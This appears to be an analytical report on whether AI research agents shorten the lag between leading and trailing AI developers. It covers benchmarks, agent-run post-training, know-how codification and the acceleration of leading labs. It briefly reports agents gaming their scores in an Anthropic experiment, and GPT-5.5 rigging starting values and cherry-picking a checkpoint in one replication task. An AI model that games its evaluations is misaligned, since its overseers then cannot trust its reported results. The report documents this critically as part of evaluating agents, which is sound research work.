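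One task is to find a better way of splitting materials-science text into tokens, so that a model can extract facts from it more accurately. The other four deal with searching images by text, explaining predictions about time series, learning new categories without forgetting old ones, and reinforcement learning. Garikaparthi and colleagues put each withheld method back and checked that it still produced roughly the published scores, so each task had a solution.

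An agent running GPT-5 tried each task three times. It beat the older methods in only 1 of the 15 runs, by 11.5%. That run, on a task from an ICML paper, also beat the paper's own method. On average the agent produced valid results for only 26.5% of the sub-tasks, so it often failed before its ideas could be judged. Garikaparthi and colleagues blame impatience, poor use of time and too much confidence in weak ideas, among other things. Progress usually stopped after about nine hours. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 performed similarly.

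The one success matters because a follower doesn't need every attempt to work. If one run in fifteen finds a better method and each costs $10 to $20 in model fees, a company can run fifty. But the success came on one of five tasks, and more attempts might not have solved the other four. Running many attempts is also worthwhile only while each one is cheap, as the previous section showed.

These models are also old now. In Prime Intellect's optimizer speedrun, where the better method was also withheld, Claude Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap to the human record. But its agents had days rather than hours, and they knew which part of the training program to improve. A follower rarely knows which part of the recipe explains a leader's advantage.

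Agents can still fall short when they are told the idea, though. Rank and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark based on the NanoGPT speedrun in which the best agents recovered only 46% of the human speedup, even with hints. Stronger agents would presumably be better at both working out a method and implementing it. Still, an agent that fails to match a withheld method might have failed to implement it even if somebody had explained it.

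### Post-training a 30-billion-parameter model

The largest independent success comes from A-EVO Lab, a laboratory at Amazon. Its *An AI ran the post-training loop for a 30B model* (2026) describes an entry to Nvidia's Nemotron Reasoning Challenge, a contest to improve the reasoning of an Nvidia base model with 30 billion parameters. The entry went through four rounds without human intervention. On 1 June 2026 it ranked 8th of about 4,000 on the public leaderboard, scoring 0.86 against 0.87 for the best human team.

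In each round, eight identical agents worked separately from the same starting recipe. They edited the recipe, launched training jobs, fixed failures and picked the best saved copy of the model. Another agent then read the results and rewrote the instructions for the next round, but it couldn't change the starting recipe, the tests or the baseline. A-EVO Lab had first tried a team of specialists, one each for data, training and evaluation, but this failed because errors built up as the agents handed unfinished work to each other.

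The most impressive part of the account is how the system handled a misleading score. The agents judged their models with an internal test, and in the third round they raised that score to 0.93 while the leaderboard score was 0.85. The system noticed the gap, stopped trying to raise the internal score, and asked for changes that might lower it but would help on the leaderboard. The leaderboard score then rose to 0.86. An experienced researcher would do the same. In Anthropic's experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, by contrast, several agents gamed their score.

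A-EVO Lab also reports that the system raised one subject's share of the training data from 5.9% to 11.1%. Scores on the other subjects improved, although the system's operators had expected them to fall. A-EVO Lab calls this a discovery but admits that nobody has repeated it. With trials this large and noisy, some of the improvement may be luck.

The lab acknowledges that it has one result, on one base model and one benchmark, and warns against reading this as a general win over human researchers. People also wrote and checked the starting recipe before the agents began. The result therefore suggests that agents can improve a good recipe without supervision, but leaves open whether they could have produced one, which is where a follower with no experience would most need help. The system used the leaderboard both to decide what to try next and to show how well it had done, and a score that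 guides a search tends to overstate the winner's performance.

Each trial was a run of several weeks on a cluster of H200s, so A-EVO Lab could not have relied on thousands of quick guesses. This makes the result better evidence about frontier training than the speedruns. The lab says the same system has since post-trained Nvidia models with 120 and 550 billion parameters. It has no human results to compare them with, so it claims only that the software works at that size, and the quality of the models is unknown.

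### Evidence from OpenAI

OpenAI has said GPT-5.6 Sol helped post-train a smaller model. "Helped" could cover anything from launching jobs to choosing the data, and an agent inside OpenAI presumably works with the company's own code and earlier recipes. The statement is therefore some evidence of how leading developers use agents, but very little evidence of what an agent could do for a company without such recipes.

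Later accounts suggest that agents have mostly carried out people's ideas. In its November report, OpenAI says that people remain central to its research. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, the company's post-training researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though models helped to implement them. Pretraining researchers gave the agents more credit. Some had worked out parts of the design with Codex, and one said it had suggested important ideas.

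Post-training is the stage where agents do best on public tests, yet it is also where OpenAI's staff give them the least credit for ideas. This may be because the public tests give an agent a base model and a score to raise, whereas OpenAI's post-training team has to decide what a good assistant should do and how to measure it. The researchers' accounts may also be biased, since people tend to remember their own contribution best. But if the first explanation is right, a follower will still need people who know which scores to raise, even if its agents can raise any score.

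## Choosing what to try and when to stop

Suppose a leader's paper leaves out eight details of a recipe, and a follower could plausibly fill each gap in two ways. Trying every combination takes 2⁸, or 256, runs. An engineer who can tell which two details matter needs only four. An agent can write the code in either case, so the engineer's advantage is research judgement. She would also need that judgement if all four runs gave bad results, to decide whether to keep going or look for the problem elsewhere.

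Wrong guesses quickly use up a lot of compute. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 149 reinforcement-learning experiments on a 7-billion-parameter model, averaging about 400 H100-hours each. At that rate, the 252 unnecessary runs would take about 100,000 H100-hours, and frontier models are far larger.

### Two unpublished research questions

Most of the tests so far give the agent a score to raise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use a "shadow evaluation" with no such score. An agent works on the main question of a paper that isn't public yet, and its authors review the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer or remember it from training.

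They used two submissions to NeurIPS 2026. One is about whether developers can control a language model's personality traits separately by changing its parameters. The other is about building a detector that warns when a model that makes predictions from tables is losing accuracy on new data, before the correct answers are available. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model fees and a separate GPU budget. It ran in OpenClaw, a harness that works with models from different companies.

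The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired their own machines, including four rented ones that kept crashing because a system directory was missing. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable drafts. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but they rejected both papers, giving the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1 out of 6.

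Kirgis and colleagues studied the logs and identified five causes of failure:

- Poor judgement of what a good paper needs. The personality agent based its case on five traits that it seemed to have picked by hand and a small training set, and gave little reason for either choice.
- Uncreative responses to criticism. AI reviewers found many of the flaws that the authors raised later. The detector agent went through ten rounds of review and revision, but mostly narrowed its claims and added caveats.
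- Failure to start again. The detector agent considered six approaches and ruled out all of them within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist.
- Poor use of time and money. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after 5. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.
- Drift from instructions. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, which is reason enough for a conference to reject them without review.

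The last two look like problems that a better harness could fix. Kirgis and colleagues tried this by giving the detector question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness, with a loop that restarted the agent whenever it stopped early. This time the agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, but it spent most of the money on a series of hypotheses and had little left to test the one it chose. It found a real dataset, whereas Opus 4.8 had relied mostly on artificial ones, but its experiments were again too small and it contributed nothing new.

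Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, over months, while the agents had six days. The agents had to hand in a paper and could not just report failure, which may have pushed them towards negative results. Some of the researchers are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, as they acknowledge. Bias is unlikely to explain scores this low, since the agents' own reviewer also rejected every draft, but this is only weak confirmation because that reviewer might reject anything.

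Kirgis and colleagues also did not test the strongest models. They could not test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic limits what it will do on frontier AI research, and Opus 5.5 was released later.

### Choosing experiments when there is a score

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested newer models and got much better results. To separate judgement from engineering, it split the work between two agents. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second agent, always Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. The eight tasks include choosing pretraining data and fine-tuning a model, and each attempt gets 40 H100-hours on a single chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best attempt on each task set the standard.

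The measure is a compute multiplier:

computing the expert needed to reach a score / computing the model needed to reach the same score

If the expert took 40 hours and the model 20, the multiplier is 2. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 0.03. Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

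Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for originality. None had a component that was new to the literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions, 72% of which combined known components. On tasks like these, choosing and combining existing methods is apparently enough to reach expert level, which helps developers who are trying to catch up with the frontier.

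The models were worse than people at telling a real improvement from noise. The strongest human experts measured the variation between runs in their first experiment and ignored any single gain smaller than that variation. Unlike the better agents in Prime Intellect's contest, Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also rarely gave up on an idea partway through, because it packed several training runs into one experiment.

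Jaffe and Sherburn then hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, so the models had to build their own tests. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts had known the scoring method. Still, the multipliers fell by about half, as one would expect if much of the agents' apparent judgement depends on frequent, reliable feedback.

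Agents show even less judgement when they choose the question themselves. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, an agent proposed five small follow-up experiments and ranked them, and a separate agent ran them all. AI auditors valued the top-ranked experiment most in 38% of cases, against 20% for a random pick. But the experiment the agent had written down first did about as well, so Kanke could detect little benefit from the ranking. Kanke also had no human judgements to check the auditors' ratings against.

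### Predicting results before running experiments

Experienced researchers choose well partly because they remember how earlier experiments turned out. Wang and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, tested whether a language model can use a written record of experiments in the same way.

Wang and colleagues collected 2,653 experiments on pretraining, post-training and serving, which took 171,862 H100-hours. They hid some of the results and asked Claude Opus 5 to predict them. The model received a description of the set-up (the base model, data, budget, current recipe and its score), the proposed change as code or settings, and a list of earlier experiments with their results. It returned one number, the expected change in the final score. The earlier experiments were supplied in the prompt, with no extra training.

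Accuracy here means rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the proposals in exactly the right order and 0 if its order is no better than chance. With records from the same set-up, the average rose from 0.51 to 0.77. With records only from other set-ups, which is closer to a follower's position, it rose from 0.63 to 0.73 on a separate group of pretraining tests.

Good predictions save computing because fewer proposals have to run. Wang and colleagues had the model pick 3 proposals out of 16 and measured what the choice cost:

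regret = gain of the best proposal − gain of the best one picked

On the pretraining tests, random picks had an average regret of 0.0111 bits per byte, a measure of prediction error. Opus 5's picks averaged 0.0025 without records and 0.0012 with records from other set-ups. Retraining an unchanged recipe from a different seed moved the score by 0.003 to 0.006, so the regret from the model's picks was usually smaller than the noise between runs. A typical experiment in the collection used 42 H100-hours, so running 3 experiments instead of 16 saves about 550 H100-hours, or $1,650 at $3 an hour. The 16 predictions cost about $6.

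The records cost far more, about $500,000 at the same rate. Wang and colleagues tried 13 models on one set-up, and the weakest model with records beat the strongest without them. They warn that this could favour organisations that already have large archives of experiments. The pretraining models had fewer than 200 million parameters, so nobody yet knows whether the predictions would be as good at frontier scale.

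Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested models without such an archive. They had agents propose and run 288 changes to programs for eight data-science competitions, then asked five models to predict the new score from the task, the code and the proposed change. Under a simple statistical model, the idea the predictions rank highest achieves on average √R² of the best idea's gain, where R² is the share of variation that the predictions capture.

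| | R² | Right about better or worse | Expected share of the best gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 36% |

These figures probably overstate the models' ability a little, because Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, while researchers choose among ideas that are all meant to help. The closed models predicted much better than the two open-weight ones, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Yet Kimi K3 almost matched Opus 5 in the optimizer speedrun, where it could test its ideas. This suggests that a follower with an open model can make up for poor predictions as long as trials take little compute.

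Agents can still benefit somewhat when an open model chooses which programs they run. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) had an agent write 15 candidate programs at each step, used Qwen3.6-27B to pick one in a knockout tournament, and ran only the winner. The agent took about 15 hours to reach a level that otherwise took it 24. They chose a tournament because language models ranked candidates more reliably than they predicted exact scores. Developers can also train a model specifically for prediction. *MLE-World* (2026) describes one that was more accurate than much larger general models and used far less GPU time.

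Deciding when to stop a run is a similar problem, but the model can also use data from the run so far. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) reports on TeaReader, a small model trained on past training runs to predict how new ones will end. A skill score of 0 means that a method predicts no better than assuming the loss will stay where it is. TeaReader scored 0.68 on pretraining and fine-tuning runs but −0.31 on reinforcement learning, where the best method in the comparison scored only 0.13. A company could probably let software stop a hopeless pretraining run, but it would still need an experienced person to make that decision for reinforcement learning, which leading developers now rely on heavily.

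### Judgement in copying and in discovery

A follower may need less judgement than the leader did. The leader had to bet that a method would work, whereas the follower knows that the result is possible and has a score to aim at. The detector agent gave up after six quick attempts, but it would have had good reason to doubt its conclusion if it had known that someone had built a working detector. GPT-3 removed similar doubts at DeepMind and Google about what was possible. In *TasteVal*, where there was a clear score, the agents reached expert level without inventing anything.

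The opposing argument is that most of the leader's judgement went into the undisclosed choices, so the follower has to exercise that judgement again. One of Wang and colleagues' examples shows why a follower can't simply copy a technique it has heard about. Variants of Muon, the method for updating parameters, had improved most of the other set-ups, so a simple statistical predictor forecast that one would improve a small model called Nanochat by 0.018 bits per byte. Nanochat's recipe already used Muon, and the change made the model worse by 0.036 bits per byte. A follower that learns of a leader's technique from a leaked document or a new employee faces the same risk.

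But Opus 5 predicted a loss of 0.035 for that change without access to any records. So a follower can already rent models that have some of the judgement needed to fit a technique into a different recipe.

Knowing the target also gives only limited help. The agents in RECLAIM had the exact figure to match and still missed it in most runs. A leader's published scores cover only some of what makes its model useful. For the rest, the follower has no number to aim at, so its position is closer to that of the agents that couldn't see the scoring method.

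A known target seems to remove most of the need for originality, but the follower still has to choose among plausible options on a limited budget. Agents now do this about as well as experts when a single chip can test each option and the score is clear. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, by two of the shadow-evaluation researchers, accepts that agents can make fast progress on work with a verifiable score, such as making models more efficient. They doubt that this will lead to explosive progress, but a follower trying to match known results doesn't need that.

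Nobody has shown that agents have the same skill at decisions that each take a large training run to check. A METR assessment that Kanke cites found no evidence that any of four frontier developers relied on agents to set research agendas or budgets in early 2026. As noted earlier, OpenAI's post-training researchers still credit people with the main ideas.

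## Storing know-how in instructions, logs and trained agents

Unlike a human engineer, a research agent usually doesn't remember a bad experiment, because its next run starts from the same model and the same prompt. For the experience to help later, somebody has to save it in written instructions, records of the work, or the parameters of a model trained on that work. A follower can copy some of these much more easily than others.

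### Written instructions

Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, describe a skill for OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. A skill is a folder of instructions and small programs that an agent loads for one kind of task. They built their skill because agents given only a prompt often stopped partway through a paper, lost track of the next claim, or counted a copied figure as a result.

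The instructions have the agent read the paper's source files, list every computational claim as a target, and work on one target at a time. Where the paper omits a detail, the agent writes down the question, its assumption, and how it tested that assumption. It must set a rule for accepting each result, such as a maximum error, before it judges the output. A recording program saves the command, outputs and error messages of each substantial run. Separate checks reject any output file that is identical to a figure from the paper, and any number supported only by a similar-looking plot. The agent can't mark the job complete until every target has passed and the final report exists.

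All of this is advice on organising and checking work. The files contain no science specific to any paper, so the agent still has to know how to train a neural network.

Hans and Bilionis ran GPT-5.4 in Codex three times on each of four papers about machine learning for physical systems. The agent had the papers' source files, a laptop and access to a university cluster, but could not use the original code. If it stopped early, it received a prepared message to resume. The runs took between 1.2 and 13 hours.

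All twelve runs finished and all 158 targets passed, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the agent had written both the targets and the rules for accepting them. It split one paper into 8 targets in each of two runs and 25 in the third. For another paper, it chose the same kind of rule in all three runs for only 5 of 11 claims. Hans and Bilionis therefore set their own error limits for 13 numerical results, based mostly on the accuracy each paper reported. Across the three runs, 37 of the 39 values fell within these limits. The other two had errors of 4.8% against a limit of 1% and 16.4% against a limit of 10%, and both had passed under the agent's own rules.

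A paper on discovering equations from data gave an example of fluid flowing past a cylinder but did not include the simulation data. The agent recovered the form of the equations and the shape of the motion, but nobody could check the exact coefficients without that data.

The study included no comparison run without the skill, so it is unclear how much the instructions helped. The papers date from 2016 to 2023 and some are very well known, so GPT-5.4's training data probably included discussions of them, and perhaps their code. Bilionis also co-wrote one of the four papers.

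Instructions are the easiest form to copy. Hans and Bilionis released the skill, the prompts and all twelve workspaces, and anyone with either company's agent can use them.

### Records of work

The twelve workspaces also contain the 25 runs that the agent later discarded. Papers almost never include discarded runs, which let a reader follow what went wrong and what the agent did about it. In one attempt at a paper on solving physical equations with neural networks, the agent made 71 recorded runs and replaced 11 of them. In its other two attempts at the same paper, it made 12 runs and replaced none.

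An agent produces a written record of its work, since each command and result passes through the model as text. Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) argue in *ML-AutoResearch* that finished papers and code leave out the failed experiments and debugging that an agent most needs to learn from.

A later agent can read the records, as Claude Opus 5 did when it used Wang and colleagues' archive to predict the results of new experiments. But a history of past attempts doesn't always lead to better ideas. In *RL Training for LLM Agents on Live Task Improvement Loops*, an independent project without peer review, Naihin and Fallah (2026) gave Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, 50 attempts to improve a short training program. The unmodified program reached a loss of 1.056. The model averaged 1.066 with a history of its earlier edits and crashes, and 1.122 without one. The history seems to have made the model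 more reliable, but its best attempt was slightly worse with the history, at 1.038 against 1.032.

The leading laboratories almost certainly hold the largest collections of these records, though this is an inference, since they don't publish their logs. They run the most large experiments, and their researchers give agents much of the work. OpenAI could estimate its agents' success rates only because it had records of what they did. Wang and colleagues had to pay for their archive, but a leading company accumulates one through research it would do anyway.

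The company also has good reason to keep the archive private, because the log of a pretraining run may show most of what a trailing developer wants to know. Meta's release of its OPT logbook was unusual for this reason. Agents can therefore turn a leading developer's know-how into text without any of it reaching a competitor.

### Training on transcripts

A follower without a large archive can generate one. For ML-AutoResearch, Cai and colleagues had GPT-5 propose 1,000 machine-learning topics, and a search found suitable public data for 914 of them. GPT-5 then wrote a starter program and a scoring script for each and tried the task itself. If something crashed, it repaired the code or rewrote it from scratch. This left 555 working tasks.

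GPT-5 attempted each task up to 256 times, producing about 34,000 transcripts. Cai and colleagues kept about 17,000 and trained small open-weight models to imitate them. Of the filters they tested, the best kept only attempts that beat the starter program. This removed attempts that failed altogether but kept transcripts that included mistakes and repairs. About 35% of the raw transcripts were too long for the models to take in whole, and leaving these out worked better than cutting them short.

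The two main tests, MLGym and MLAgentBench, give an agent a working program and a limited number of steps to improve it. Higher scores are better, and each reported score is the average of three runs.

| Model | MLGym, before training | MLGym, after | MLAgentBench, before | MLAgentBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.911 | 0.963 | 0.000 | 0.101 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.892 | 0.973 | 0.044 | 0.215 |
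| Qwen3-14B | 0.929 | 0.984 | 0.126 | 0.420 |

The MLGym gains are between 5.7% and 9.1%. The MLAgentBench gains look larger, but for the two smaller models they are about the size of the variation between repeated runs. The training mostly improved basic working habits. Before training, the models often repeated the same useless edit until they ran out of steps. Afterwards they usually escaped such loops, and their most common failure was submitting work in the wrong format. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that imitation doesn't teach a model to look for new ideas.

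Cai and colleagues also replaced GPT-5 with the open-weight Qwen3-32B as the source of the transcripts. The gains on MLGym fell to about 3%, and the 8-billion-parameter model did worse than before in one of the three repeats. GPT-5 had still built the tasks, so a follower could do part of this without a leader's model, but with weaker results. They had not released their code or data when they wrote the paper, so others can copy the method but would have to rebuild the archive.

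Naihin and Fallah trained Qwen3-14B on the outcomes of 7,920 of its own experiments. Each attempt started from the original program, with no history in the prompt. After training, the model's average over 50 fresh attempts improved from 1.122 to 1.060. It had learnt to prefer smaller networks, which fit more training steps into the fixed five minutes. Its written reasoning referred to earlier attempts that were not in its prompt, though it tended to mix up their results. By the hundredth of 495 training steps, only about 10% of its proposals were new, despite a reward for novelty. Claude Opus 4.6 did better on the same task with no special training, averaging 1.036. A developer trying to catch up may therefore gain more by switching to a stronger general model than by training a weak one on a narrow task.

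### Faraday and the Replica test

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* describes how a company called Inherent tried to train an agent's judgement rather than its coding. The agent, Faraday, is a version of Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. Faraday plans the experiments, and GPT-5.5, a far larger model running in Codex, writes the code.

Inherent built Replica, a set of 310 tasks drawn from 100 papers published between 1990 and 2026. Each task removes one results figure from a paper, and the agent must regenerate it by running real experiments. It gets an hour and one-seventh of an H200 GPU. Many of the original experiments are too big for that, so the agent has to decide how to shrink them while preserving what they were meant to show. The 242 training tasks come from machine-learning papers, and the 68 test tasks come from papers that apply AI to science.

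GPT-5.5 also scores the attempts. It uses a separate checklist for each task, which covers how well the result supports the paper's claim, whether the agent really implemented the method, and whether it was honest, among other things. In training, Faraday tries each task eight times, and the training method compares each attempt's score r with the others:

advantage of an attempt = r − average score of the other seven

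If an attempt scores 0.7 and the others average 0.5, its advantage is 0.2, and training makes its actions more likely. The judge also estimates how much each step contributed, so that the decisive steps change the model most. When Inherent stopped weighting steps this way, training collapsed after about 50 updates.

Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks, which it had trained on. It beat both on 60% of the test tasks, where its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. Before training, the same model with the same access to Codex was the weakest agent in the comparison, so the training improved its performance.

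In one task, Faraday had to train a small network to produce a regular pattern, and the training failed. When its coding agent began to set the network's parameters by hand, Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly. GPT-5.5, working alone on the same task, chose starting values that steered the network towards the answer and then picked a favourable saved copy, both of which an experienced supervisor would have objected to.

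Inherent also tested whether written advice could achieve the same. Over 24 rounds, Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote the GPT-5.5 agent's prompt using the results and the judge's comments. The final version tells the agent to list every constant before it starts coding, and to retune the learning rate if training fails instead of building the answer by hand. The advice is good, but the scores barely moved, as Polanyi's example of the driving manual would suggest. However, the prompt drew on about 1,900 attempts, while Faraday's training appears to have used more than 50,000, so better instructions might still close some of the gap.

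Inherent built both the agent and the test, and the evidence that the judge's rankings reflect human taste is weak. On ten tasks chosen because two versions of the judge disagreed about them, its rankings had a correlation of 0.19 with those of human experts, where 1 means the same order. The experts' correlation with one another was only 0.30. In a separate blind comparison, experts ranked Faraday above both rivals in 29 of 41 cases. But Inherent had picked cases where the judge put Faraday well ahead, so the result is weak evidence of Faraday's average performance.

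A trained model is a file that anyone with access can copy. Its skill also seems to carry over to new tools, since a version of Faraday trained with the weaker GPT-5.4 mini as its coder did better when Inherent switched the coder to GPT-5.5. A follower without the file could repeat the training, because the paper describes most of the method, but it would need GPUs, a strong coding agent and a reliable judge. What the model had learnt would also be hard to inspect. Removing a bad habit from a model usually means training it again, whereas an engineer can delete a bad line from an instruction file.

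### Writing know-how down and spreading it

Cowan, David and Foray's argument implies that cheap agents will lead companies to codify more know-how, but codified know-how spreads only if others can get access to it. Hans and Bilionis's skill is codified and public. A leading laboratory's logs may hold far more know-how, but followers can't read them.

Know-how can also spread without anyone writing it down, because a follower that downloads a capable open-weight model gets some skill at debugging and choosing experiments. On the evidence so far, such models may help followers more than public instruction files, which mostly cover how to organise and check the work.

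Codified know-how also leaks more easily. Collins's go-betweens could not pass on how to build a laser because they had never built one, but someone can pass on a folder of logs without such experience, provided that the recipient has an agent that can use it. A company that once lost know-how mainly when staff left could now lose a good deal of it if someone copies one folder, so a leading developer that records more of its know-how has more to protect.

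## What happens to the leaders' lead

The leaders' lead can be measured as a lag, which is the time a follower needs to match a leader's earlier model, or as a capability gap, which is how much better the leader's model is on a given day. Because leaders use research agents too, agents can shorten the lag without narrowing the gap.

### A simple model

A follower's lag is the sum of three periods:

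lag = time to learn the idea + time to rebuild the craft + time to get chips and train

"Craft" covers the steps that call for tacit know-how, such as debugging, finding settings and choosing data. The leader goes on improving while the follower works, so

capability gap = lag × leader's pace

Suppose a follower needs one month to learn an idea, three to work out the craft and two to train the model. Its lag is 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 months, so the gap is six months of progress at the leader's present pace. If agents make the craft stage three times faster, the lag falls to 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 months and the gap to four months of progress. But if agents also raise the leader's pace by half, the gap is 4 × 1.5 = 6 months of progress at the original pace, so the follower gets each capability two months sooner but is still as far behind.

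Craft accounts for only half of the six-month lag in this example. Even if agents eliminated that half, the follower would trail by three months. A leader that had doubled its pace would make as much progress in those three months as it used to make in six, so it would be as far ahead as before.

The numbers are invented, and the real split varies a lot. In the GPT-3 case, about sixteen months passed before Meta started its project, and better agents would not have shortened that wait. The model also assumes that a follower can rebuild several advances at once. If the leader develops new methods twice as fast, a follower with a fixed number of staff and chips may fall further behind every month.

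### How far followers trail

The best estimates of how far followers lag behind the leaders come from the research group Epoch AI. It compares open-weight models with the best closed ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Most leading open-weight developers are followers, so the open-weight lag is a reasonable proxy for the followers' lag, although some followers keep their models closed.

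In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated the average lag at three months, or about 7 points. In May 2026 it estimated that the lag since January had been four months, or 8 points, which is roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Followers trail further in some skills. The UK AI Security Institute found that the best open models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for cyber in October, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

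These estimates don't suggest that agents have shortened the lag so far, but they don't rule it out. The change from three months to four is small enough that the timing of a few releases could explain it, and the general estimate dates from May, before most of the agents that did well in the tests described earlier were released. A model that a follower trains with this autumn's agents won't appear in the figures for some months.

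A short lag in time can also hide a wide gap in performance. In June 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index compiled by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, matching GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier. But by then Claude Fable 5 stood at 60 (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*), so the leaders had gained nine points in those 3.4 months.

Microsoft has provided a rare direct comparison of a follower's pretraining with a leader's. According to the blogger thezvi, it ran its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's private evaluation set and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 (lower is better), which it described as in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July and has since moved well past it. Microsoft is hardly a typical follower, since it has far more money than most, had OpenAI's permission to use the evaluation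 set, and builds its model with the same tokenizer.

### How much faster the leaders are moving

At the start of 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August median daily use was worth more than $600 at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, and OpenAI put the 90th percentile above $7,000. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, describes a chart on which the median stayed near $150 from June into July and then climbed steeply. The research organisation as a whole ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, whereas before June the agents had worked fewer hours than the people.

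The researchers used an average of at least $940 each a day, since a tenth of them used $7,000 or more and another four-tenths used $600 or more. A follower with 200 researchers would pay about $47 million to match that over a year of 250 working days. A well-funded company could afford it, though OpenAI presumably pays much less to run its own models on its own machines.

Spending is only an input to research. OpenAI also reports that each researcher ran more experiments in August than in any month since it began counting in January 2025. But its chip supply had grown too, and the company expects overall progress to rise more slowly than such measures.

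The most direct evidence on pace comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine its records and interview its staff from 12 August to 29 October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considers a speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times plausible. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

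METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speed-up. It attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, with a great deal of uncertainty. On that estimate, AI alone would have raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times its previous level.

Put into the model, METR's range gives very different results. The table shows the gap in months of progress at the leader's old pace.

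| Leader's pace | Agents don't help the follower (lag of 6 months) | Craft three times faster (4 months) | Craft takes no time (3 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 1.3 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 3.9 |
| 1.9 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| 3.0 | 18.0 | 12.0 | 9.0 |

At the low end of METR's range, a follower that did its craft work three times faster would narrow the gap a little. At 1.9, the gap would widen by about a quarter, and a follower would have to do nearly all its craft work instantly to keep the gap from widening.

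The figure of 1.9 may be too high. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, and METR notes that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate any comparison with that period. Anthropic's earlier estimates were lower. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites estimates of at least 1.5 times, published with Opus 5.5, and 1.7 times, published with Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considers this very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) similarly found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the staff survey behind it was small and badly framed.

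Tests of public models don't clearly show the acceleration. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), from the think tank Institute for Progress, reports that Epoch AI's benchmarking had found no recent speed-up as of August. If Anthropic's fastest gains are in models it hasn't released, both findings can be right, and followers are further behind than the published lag implies.

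### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

A leader whose pace has risen once will pull ahead by a certain amount and stay there. The follower's position is much worse if each better model speeds up the work on the next. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when that would happen. Progress accelerates by itself, with no growth in staff or chips, if

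return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing a developer needs to reach a given capability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the effect of research effort on efficiency at about 1, so 15% more effort yields about 15% more efficiency. They estimate the effect of efficiency on capability at about 6.5, so a 15% gain in efficiency adds roughly one point of capability. An extra point must therefore raise research effort by at least 15% to produce the next one.

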